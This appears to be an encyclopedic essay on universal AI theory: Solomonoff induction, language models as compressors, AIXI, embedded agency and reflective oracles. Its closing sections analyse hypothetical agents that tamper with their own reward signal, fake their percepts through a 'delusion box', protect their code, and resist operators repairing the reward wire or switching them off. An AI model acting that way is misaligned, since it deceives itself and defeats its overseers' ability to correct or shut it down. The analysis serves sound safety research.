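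Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives still lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) Chinchilla's result on text is less informative, because its training data included Wikipedia. The small network, with 3.2 million parameters, more than doubled the size of the images, so training on text does not by itself produce a general compressor. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's success to in-context learning, since its compression improved as it processed more of each piece.

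The last row includes the bytes needed to send the model, a requirement that also keeps large language models from winning the Hutter Prize. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 times as much space as the data. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for models small enough to compete with standard compression programs even when the compressed size includes the model's parameters. They trained networks on 165 GB of text, images or audio, or combinations of these. They found that small models could do well on several kinds of data but generally did poorly on kinds missing from their training.

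Sender and receiver can also avoid transmitting the parameters by starting with the same untrained network and training it on the data as they go. The sender then transmits only the training program and the compressed data. Delétang and colleagues considered this too resource-intensive for their models, but the compressor NNCP works this way. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that variants of NNCP and of CMIX, which combines many neural networks, hold the top two places in the Large Text Compression Benchmark.

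Counting parameters may also exaggerate how complex a network is. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect Solomonoff's $M$ with singular learning theory, which studies models where different parameter settings can give the same predictions. For any statistical model in a broad computable class, they construct a single program that picks parameters at random and generates data from them. Because $M$ includes this program, its code length for $n$ independent observations satisfies

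$$-\log M(X^n)\ \le\ nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1).$$

The first term on the right is the total loss with the best parameters $w_0$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ works like an effective parameter count, and $m$ is a whole number that makes a small correction. In ordinary models $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, but it can be much smaller when many parameter settings are equivalent. With 2,000 parameters and a million observations, the second term is about 20,000 bits if $\lambda$ is 1,000 and about 1,000 bits if $\lambda$ is 50. The theorem shows that $M$ predicts nearly as well as a Bayesian who averages over all the model's parameter settings, but it does not show that a trained network predicts nearly as well as $M$.

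### Training on random programs

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues made step 4 unnecessary in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) by generating the training data themselves. They ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on program length and running time, and trained several kinds of neural network to predict the output. As in Legg and Veness's test, random sampling produces short programs more often, so the data follow a bounded version of the universal prior and nobody has to compute $K$. In principle, relaxing the limits and enlarging the networks would bring the networks closer to Solomonoff's predictor.

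Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, predicted these data best, according to Nathan Young's *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. They did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Young attributes this to how the networks represented each symbol's position, citing *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a later review by the same group (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026). A low loss alone does not show how close a network came to the ideal mixture, because computing that mixture exactly requires running every program within the limits.

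Young also points out that Solomonoff's predictor works on one sequence, whereas a language model learns from many separate documents. Joining the documents into one long sequence adds information about their order that the documents themselves don't contain. Young's alternative starts with weights on all universal machines and updates them after each document. Its total log-loss exceeds that of the true source by at most $-\log_2$ of the source's initial weight, however large the dataset. If this limit is 1,000 bits, the average excess over a million documents is at most 0.001 bits per document. Each update amounts to switching to a reference machine that suits the data better, so training in effect learns the reference machine. The scheme is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's predictor.

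### How much does a small error cost?

Step 5 assumes that a network close to the lowest loss predicts almost as well as the ideal mixture. For a network whose expected code length is $\eta$ bits above the minimum, Li and Teng prove that the total squared error $S$ on a source of weight $w_\mu$ satisfies

$$S(\mu,\rho)\ \le\ 1.10\left(\log_2\frac1{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The first term matches the bound in the convergence theorem for the exact mixture, up to a constant factor. The second can be very large for a rare source, but the average excess error over sources, weighted as in training, is at most $\eta\ln2$.

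Test data usually have different proportions from training data. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which any source is more common in the test than in training. Li and Teng compare the network with an ideal mixture that has the correct weights for the test, and prove that the network's average extra error is at most

$$\ln2\,\bigl(\sqrt{\log_2C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\bigr)^2 .$$

The table gives this limit for the exact training mixture and for a network that is a hundredth of a bit away from it.

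| $C$ | Limit with $\eta=0$ | Limit with $\eta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 129 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 7,560 |

A completely wrong prediction adds 2 to the total, so the last limit would allow 3,780 of them. $C$ might be a million for a test made up entirely of a type of task that accounted for a millionth of the training data. If developers raised that share to 1% and the retrained network was again within 0.01 bits of the minimum, $C$ would fall to 100 and the limit on the total to about 9.

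The theorem also supports replay, the practice of mixing old data into later training so that a model does not forget what it learned. With equal amounts of old and new data, $C$ is at most 2 and the limit is about 0.9 for each.

Approximation also makes the choice of reference machine more important. A ten-bit translator between two machines adds at most ten errors for an exact predictor, but in Li and Teng's bound for an approximate predictor, it can multiply the effect of $\eta$ by $4^{10}$, or about a million.

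Li and Teng suggest that their results help explain why language models do well on benchmarks but can do badly on rare tasks. The theorems show that a model can do both, but rare tasks may also be harder for other reasons. The result for networks trained on a finite sample assumes that test sequences are as long as training sequences, so it does not cover the longer sequences that Grau-Moya's networks handled poorly.

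### The case against

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that language models find statistical regularities and do not estimate algorithmic probability. Two of the three also worked on SuperARC. The paper starts from the same equation as step 2. Log-loss rewards a network for matching the distribution of its training data and gives no extra weight to shorter programs. Any preference for shorter programs has to come from the data, the network's design or some additional procedure.

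This is correct and consistent with Grau-Moya's experiment, where the preference came from the random programs. It counts against Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei's stronger claim, made in 2025, that ordinary training of language models already approximates Solomonoff's prior. Wan and Mei turn a trained model into a family of programs by combining it with an arithmetic decoder and the compressed data. The better the model compresses a string, the shorter these programs are and the more weight they have in the universal prior.

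Zenil and colleagues reply that this gives only a lower bound on the string's probability, and that the bound could be far too low. For example, a model that cannot run code and has not memorised the digits of π needs about 3.3 bits to encode each digit. Its program for a million digits is over 3 million bits long, while a program that calculates them might need only a few hundred bits. In a later version of their paper, Wan and Mei assume that the bound is close to the true value.

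Zenil and colleagues also consider compression a weak test, because a program can exploit repetition and common patterns without finding the rule that produced the data. In one experiment, they showed several predictors the first 16 bits of 48 sequences with simple rules and asked for the next 64. A small Transformer got 54% right, barely better than guessing. A method that averaged all the candidate rules that fitted the 16 bits got 75%, and giving shorter rules more weight lowered its score to 65%. But the Transformer had trained only on those 16 bits, while the averaging method started with a list that included the correct rule.

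In a more relevant test, they asked 26 real language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, to predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared each model with the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts the next digit from how often each digit has appeared so far. By dominance, a mixture that gives the KT code a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32, bits behind it. After 24 digits, every model was further behind than this on its worst sequence, with gaps ranging from 4.5 to 128 bits and a median of 36.5.

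However, the limit of 3.32 bits depends on the weight of 0.1. If the shortest program for the KT code takes 100 bits, Solomonoff's predictor could fall about 100 bits behind and still satisfy its guarantee. Most of the models were within that range. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have a larger limit, so they followed some models for 256 digits. Three settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further behind. A gap that keeps growing is better evidence against a universal mixture, though 256 digits are too few to show that the growth would never stop.

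The results also depended on how the digits were presented. One measure placed each model on a scale where 0 means its losses follow program length and 1 means they do not. Adding a space after each digit changed one model's score from 2.47 to −1.74. Zenil and colleagues propose a more decisive test, which would use sequences that ordinary compressors shrink equally but whose shortest programs differ in length.

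### What the mathematical proofs show

Zenil and colleagues also say that a model trained only to reproduce its own output cannot lower its loss by changing, since an exact copy already has the lowest loss. They argue that lasting self-improvement requires a system to build explicit models, such as programs or equations, and to test them against something outside itself. They would accept as a counterexample a system that keeps making verified discoveries in changing fields without doing either of these things or anything equivalent.

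AI systems have since made difficult discoveries. Examples in Genewein and colleagues' report include the Navier-Stokes proof and a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. The second proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zenil and colleagues count a proof checker as an outside test, so these results are not the counterexample they describe. They also regard recent systems such as Fable and Astra as more than purely statistical language models.

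But a proof checker can only accept or reject what it receives. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are $10^{2000}$ strings of 1,000 characters, and a system guessing blindly would almost certainly never find a proof, so the trained network has to make good proposals likely enough for a search to find them. Zenil and colleagues also define "symbolic model synthesis" by what a system does, so a neural network that builds and tests explicit models would qualify. AI systems in mathematics already meet this definition, and the requirement rules out less than the paper's title suggests.

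The proofs do not show whether language models estimate algorithmic probability, because a system could be excellent at mathematics while its predictions followed weights very different from $2^{-K}$.

### From a predictor to a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues combine the argument about pretraining with recent work on ideal agents, including Self-AIXI, which suggests that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. The resulting recipe is to train an increasingly universal predictor and then add explicit planning, with extra computation for search while the system is in use. They conjecture that current methods could go "quite far" towards general intelligence, and perhaps reach superintelligence without a fundamental theoretical obstacle. Their conjecture assumes that networks can represent the necessary predictions and that training can find them.

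They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". In practice, current models are still weak at learning continually, handling very long contexts and planning reliably. It is also unclear how closely the software around today's AI agents, or their training with rewards, matches the planning part of the recipe. They add that Universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

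Their discussion of search gives a reason to think the two parts would work well together. Adding computing power to a brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem. Progress has come from better ways of deciding where to look, which a trained predictor can provide.

Planning also makes the predictor's errors more dangerous. Suppose a planner compares a million plans and the predictor wrongly rates ten of them as excellent. The average error is tiny, but the planner will probably choose one of those ten because it looks for the highest rating. Li and Teng's average-case theorem does not rule this out, since planning can lead to situations that were rare in training. A proof checker catches such mistakes before they matter, but there is no equally reliable check for a company's strategy.

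A predictor trained on records of other people's actions can mislead a planner even when its predictions are accurate. Genewein and colleagues mention briefly that such records may lack the causal information needed for decisions. For example, if doctors give a certain drug mainly to dying patients, a model of hospital records correctly predicts that patients who receive it often die. An agent that chose treatments by this prediction would withhold the drug from people it could save. AIXI's mixture treats the agent's own actions as inputs, so the agent's choice of a drug does not count as evidence that the patient is dying. A language model with a planner attached would have to learn the difference between choosing an action and observing someone else's, for instance by acting and observing the results.

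## Does the model fit an agent that is part of its world?

AIXI's equation describes the agent and the environment as two separate programs that exchange messages. A real robot is part of its environment. Its processor is made of the same kinds of atoms as the floor under it, and it stops working when someone cuts the power.

The definitions separate the agent from its world in three ways. The agent computes outside the environment, so its thinking uses none of the environment's time, memory or energy. The environment receives only the agent's actions, so it can't read or change the agent's program. The definitions also count any high number on the reward channel as success, which makes sense only if the agent can't get one by tampering with the channel.

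In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring compare this arrangement to dualism in the theory of mind, a criticism that Bennett later repeated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, an agent outside his world for whom AIXI is a good model, with Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as the rest of her world. Emmy's search for a good plan may also endanger her by starting subprocesses within her that pursue their own goals.

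### What AIXI cannot represent

Suppose a robot runs a program close to AIXI, has 100 steps left, and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends working. A detour around a strong magnet would use up five steps. If the robot passes the magnet, its memory will fail and it will turn left at every junction from then on, earning nothing. AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future step, so the robot plans as if it will still choose the best action after passing the magnet. It expects a total reward of 100 from the direct route and 95 from the detour, so it drives past the magnet.

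AIXI's hypotheses include a world in which every command sent after the magnet results in a left turn, because that world is computable. AIXI could come to assign it a high probability by watching other robots. But nothing in the framework connects this hypothesis to the agent's own hardware, and an agent can't learn from damage that ends its ability to learn. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its computer or memory. They add that AIXI cannot, even in principle, predict that people will give it more efficient code.

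A world that contains another AIXI poses a different problem. AIXI's hypotheses are environments that a program can at least approximate from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so a world with a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses. Suppose two AIXIs keep meeting in a narrow street, and both get a reward if they swerve to the same side. The convergence theorem no longer guarantees that either agent will learn to predict the other, because neither gives any weight to its true environment. They may still keep swerving to the same side, because if both have kept left a thousand times, a short program predicts that they will do so again.

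### Intelligence embedded in space and time

Orseau and Ring start from bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell defined in 1995. It ranks the programs that can run on a given machine. If a program has no action ready at the end of a time step, the machine takes a default action.

Orseau and Ring then move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines what that program will actually be, so a technician or a power surge can change it. Finally, they let the environment run the program as well, which removes the outside computer. The best agent is then

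$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the initial program, of at most $\tilde l$ bits, the most the programmers are willing to write. The distribution $\rho$ is the best available estimate of how the world works. It gives the probability of each possible next state $\pi_t$ of the agent's part of the world. The function $u$ scores each history between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ discounts later scores.

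This equation has a single maximum at the start, whereas AIXI's has one at every future step. Once the initial program $\pi_1$ is running, the laws of the world determine everything, including the agent's decisions. The only real choice happens in the process that produced $\pi_1$, and Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers are part of the environment too.

They illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent is a square patch of cells, and its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose a glider will arrive at step 500. One patch needs 1,000 steps to work out a perfect defence, while another follows a crude rule and moves its heart aside at step 50. The glider destroys the first patch's heart halfway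 through its calculation, whereas the environments behind the Legg-Hutter score would not change until the calculation was finished.

So this definition accounts for computing time and memory without a separate limit on either. It also covers agents that die, expect upgrades, or improve the hardware they run on. Because only finitely many programs fit into $\tilde l$ bits, the best agent is a finite program, unlike AIXI.

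This definition is less general because calculating $V$ requires a $\rho$ that describes our universe. Orseau and Ring write that we greatly lack insight into it. The more accurate $\rho$ is, the more a program can succeed with ready-made answers to our world's problems, without being good at learning. The boundary between the agent and its surroundings may also disappear after a few steps, so that $\pi_t$ is just the part of the world that the utility function takes as input. The guarantees are also weaker. An environment that can read code could give a reward of 0 to one particular agent and 1 to all others, so no reward-seeking agent eventually does as well as every other agent in every environment.

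An agent inside the world also has to reason about itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by evaluating every possible program and taking the best one, which will handle self-reference as well as it needs to, but this doesn't help someone who has to write the program. *New paper* (2014), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, announces work that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares did for the institute on an agent that reasons about its future versions in formal logic. With a naive approach, the agent can put off an important task forever, because each day it concludes that a later version will do it.

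### A chance of dying

AIXI's mixture already contains something that resembles death. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step:

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

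Without a new percept, the agent has no history to base its next action on, so the interaction stops. The agent provably values this outcome exactly as it would value a reward of 0 at every future step. This 0 comes from the formula, in which futures that never happen add nothing to the sum, rather than from a choice about how to value death.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example. A safe action earns 1 at each step. A risky action earns 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always playing safe is worth $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$. Always taking the risk gives a $2^{-t}$ chance of collecting the reward at step $t$, so it is worth $2\,(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots)=\tfrac23$, and the agent plays safe.

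Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best for an agent that cannot die, because every policy loses the same amount. But a mortal agent loses 1 only at the steps when it is alive. Playing safe is now worth 0 and taking the risk is worth $\tfrac13$, so the agent takes the risk. Martin and colleagues prove a more extreme result for an agent that knows its environment. The agent never takes an action that means certain death if no reward is negative and some action has a positive value, but it takes such an action as soon as one is available if all rewards are negative.

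They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also dangerous and would need a relatively safe way to end its existence.

Learning makes the agent's estimate of the danger less accurate. Compare a world with a 10% risk of death at each step and an otherwise identical safe world. If both start with equal weight, the safe world has nearly 200 times the weight of the other after the agent survives 50 steps. Only the agent's death could count against the safe world, and the agent can't learn from that. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes therefore tends to zero, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would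 be fatal.

### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. A program may stop printing simply because it is a poor model that has run out of predictions, while the world carries on. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then considers every ordinary probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure $\nu$ does, a set they call $\mathrm{Core}(\nu)$. It values a policy by the worst of these distributions:

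$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\in\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}\mathbf E_p[u].$$

The left-hand side is a Choquet integral, which extends expected value to probabilities that need not add up. Here $u$ is the utility of the whole history. In the example, the worst outcome after the predictions run out is a reward of 1 at every later step. The table compares the two readings.

| Subtracted from every reward | Safe, both readings | Risky, as death | Risky, as ignorance |
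|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.33 | −1.67 |

If the missing probability means ignorance, the risky policy is always better by one third. Shifting the rewards no longer affects this difference, because every distribution in the set is complete, so the shift changes the expected reward by the same amount under each one. The two readings agree whenever the lowest possible reward is 0, as in the usual definition of AIXI. The value of 0 for death in that definition can therefore be seen as pessimism about an unknown future.

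Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the history. Without continuity there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can press a button once and earns $1-\tfrac1t$ for pressing it at step $t$, waiting one more step always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing. If a program can approach a continuous, non-negative utility from below, a program can also approach the value of the best policy from below. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and that a good way of rescaling the probabilities might be better.

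### Agents that predict one another

Two agents that learn about each other can fail to model each other correctly even if neither uses AIXI's uncomputable mixture. Suppose A and B each show one side of a coin, and A wins if the sides match while B wins if they differ. Each assumes the other is flipping a biased coin and tries to learn which way it is biased. A will then show whichever side B has shown more often, but this strategy isn't among B's hypotheses. If B adds it, B will start to show the side it has shown less often, which isn't among A's hypotheses. If A adds that strategy, A's behavior will change too.

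This is the grain-of-truth problem. Solving it requires a class of hypotheses large enough to include the agents that reason with that class. With such a class, Bayesian agents learn to predict one another. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that in repeated games their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

Reflective oracles provide such a class. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, prints 1 with a probability above $p$. A program might query the oracle about whether it will itself print 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. A fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle may give either answer when the probability equals $p$.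 To choose between two actions, an agent only has to compare their expected rewards, which it can also do by querying the oracle. The agent is therefore a program that uses the oracle, just like the environments it considers.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. Leike and colleagues showed a year later that some are limit computable, so a program can converge to their answers. Reflective oracles let AIXI-like agents model one another, but each agent still treats itself as separate from its environment.

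### One program for agent and world

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google remove this separation from the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent keeps a mixture $\rho$ of universes and updates it after every action and every percept. The probabilities $\rho$ assigns to the next action are the agent's model of itself.

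An agent of this kind can treat its own action as evidence about others. Suppose two AIs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent thinks there is an even chance that the other AI is its exact copy, and otherwise expects it to choose at random. Suppose also that its own choice tells it nothing about whether it faces a copy. Then

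$$\text{cooperate: } \tfrac12(0.6)+\tfrac12(0.3)=0.45,\qquad \text{defect: } \tfrac12(0.2)+\tfrac12(0.6)=0.40 .$$

The agent cooperates, following evidential decision theory, which favours the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against a copy, because the agent cannot influence the copy's choice. The universal prior encourages evidential reasoning because a universe in which two agents run the same program is simpler than one in which they run different programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

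They chose evidential decision theory partly because it permits this cooperation, and partly because today's prediction models estimate conditional probabilities. But an agent that uses this theory, like the planner trained on hospital records, may take its own prescription as evidence that the patient is dying. Seeing the results of its own prescriptions would correct this mistake, but the agent has to make some prescriptions first.

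The hypotheses still have to include universes with such agents in them. Meulemans and colleagues solve this once with reflective oracles and once with a new device, the reflective universal inductor. This is a universal predictor whose hypotheses are programs that can consult the predictor itself. Unlike a reflective oracle, it ignores programs that never finish, instead of assigning their probability arbitrarily. In return, all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The main results are:

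| Result | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The agent's predictions of its actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities | The true universe has positive weight |
| A group of agents approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium | The same, and the mixture gives every history a positive probability |
| Agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead approximately do so too | The same, and the number of steps grows without limit |
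| Some class includes all computable universes and those that add such agents to a computable environment | An oracle |

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. This is a weak condition when agents don't know how their actions lead to rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies, however bad, form such an equilibrium under suitable beliefs. As with the dogmatic prior, each agent can believe that any other behaviour would be disastrous, so it never tries anything else and never finds out that it is wrong.

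Genewein and colleagues write in their 2026 report that this theory addresses AIXI's inability to represent itself and other AIXIs. The agent can represent both, but when it plans over all future steps, it replaces its self-model with the best possible policy, so it appears to repeat AIXI's mistake in the example of the robot at the magnet. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead uses its self-model to predict its later actions, and could in principle foresee that it will keep turning left. Both agents still compute with an oracle that uses none of the universe's resources, and both take their reward from their percepts.

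### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examine what happens when an agent can control its own percepts. They place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. With each action the agent also sends the box a program, which can change the next observation in any way before the agent receives it. They consider four kinds of agent, each of which seeks something different.

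**Reward.** The agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work if so. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Honest work is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, since it could earn 1 at every step if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

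If honest work earns 0.5 on average, this threshold is two thirds.

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If the box can fake the necessary observation in one step and actually reaching the goal takes ten, the agent uses the box when $P$ exceeds $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%.

**Correct predictions.** The agent makes the box print something easy to predict, which cuts it off from the real world.

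The **knowledge-seeking agent** wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. The box shows only what its program produces, so the agent learns nothing more about the world while using it. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will not use the box consistently.

They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. With the box switched on, the reward-seeking agent gets the maximum reward at every step as long as its code stays intact. In a simplified case, they show that the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. It falsifies only its reward, so it can still watch for danger. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because faking their observations hides dangers from them. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but survival is not its only aim.

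Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They argue for most of their claims rather than proving them. They also assume deterministic environments, where every surprise rules out some hypothesis about the environment. In a world with real randomness, an agent that sought only surprise could watch coin flips forever. A knowledge-seeking agent also has no reason to do what people want, since it values them only as a source of information.

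### Would the agent take control of its reward?

The delusion box is an abstraction, but an agent may be able to physically reach its reward channel. According to LessWrong's *Delusion Box*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control this channel, so its users could not train it to do what they wanted. Wyeth and Hutter cite *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, for the view that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they used.

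Suppose an operator presses a button when a robot has cleaned a room, and the button sends a signal down a wire. The robot's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that the operator's approval produces the reward and the hypothesis that any signal on the wire does. If the robot earns 0.5 per step by cleaning and gives the second hypothesis a weight of 0.2, the calculation for the two levers applies. The robot gives up a step of work to try sending its own signal but could earn 1 at every later step, so the attempt is worthwhile when more than four steps remain. If the attempt works, the robot has a reason to stop anyone from repairing the wire or switching it off, because these are now the main threats to its reward.

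This conclusion needs several assumptions. The agent must think of the second hypothesis and give it enough weight, and some available action must reach the wire. The agent must also expect to lose little if an attempt fails. If the robot expected the operator to dismantle it after a failed attempt, it might never try, just as AIXI never pulls a lever that it thinks will probably destroy it. Finally, the agent must maximise the signal. AIXI does so by definition, but a system trained with rewards might end up pursuing something else.

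Legg and Hutter conceded that it would be more accurate to separate the goal system, which issues the reward, from the environment. But separating them in the diagram would not protect a real goal system, which is a physical device that a capable agent might reach.

Wyeth and Hutter's general utility functions let people specify goals other than reward. However, these functions still depend on a history of actions and percepts, and the agent can falsify its percepts. The goal-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's paper has a utility function of this kind, and it uses the delusion box to falsify its percepts.

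Hibbard's alternative is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its percepts. An agent that cares whether the room is clean would then reject the delusion box, because its model predicts that the box will leave the room dirty. This requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an inaccurate one causes much simpler failures anyway, such as shooting oneself in the head after mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. A further difficulty for an agent like AIXI is that its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that print percepts, and many have no variable that stands for a clean room. Someone would have to define what counts as a clean room in each of these programs.
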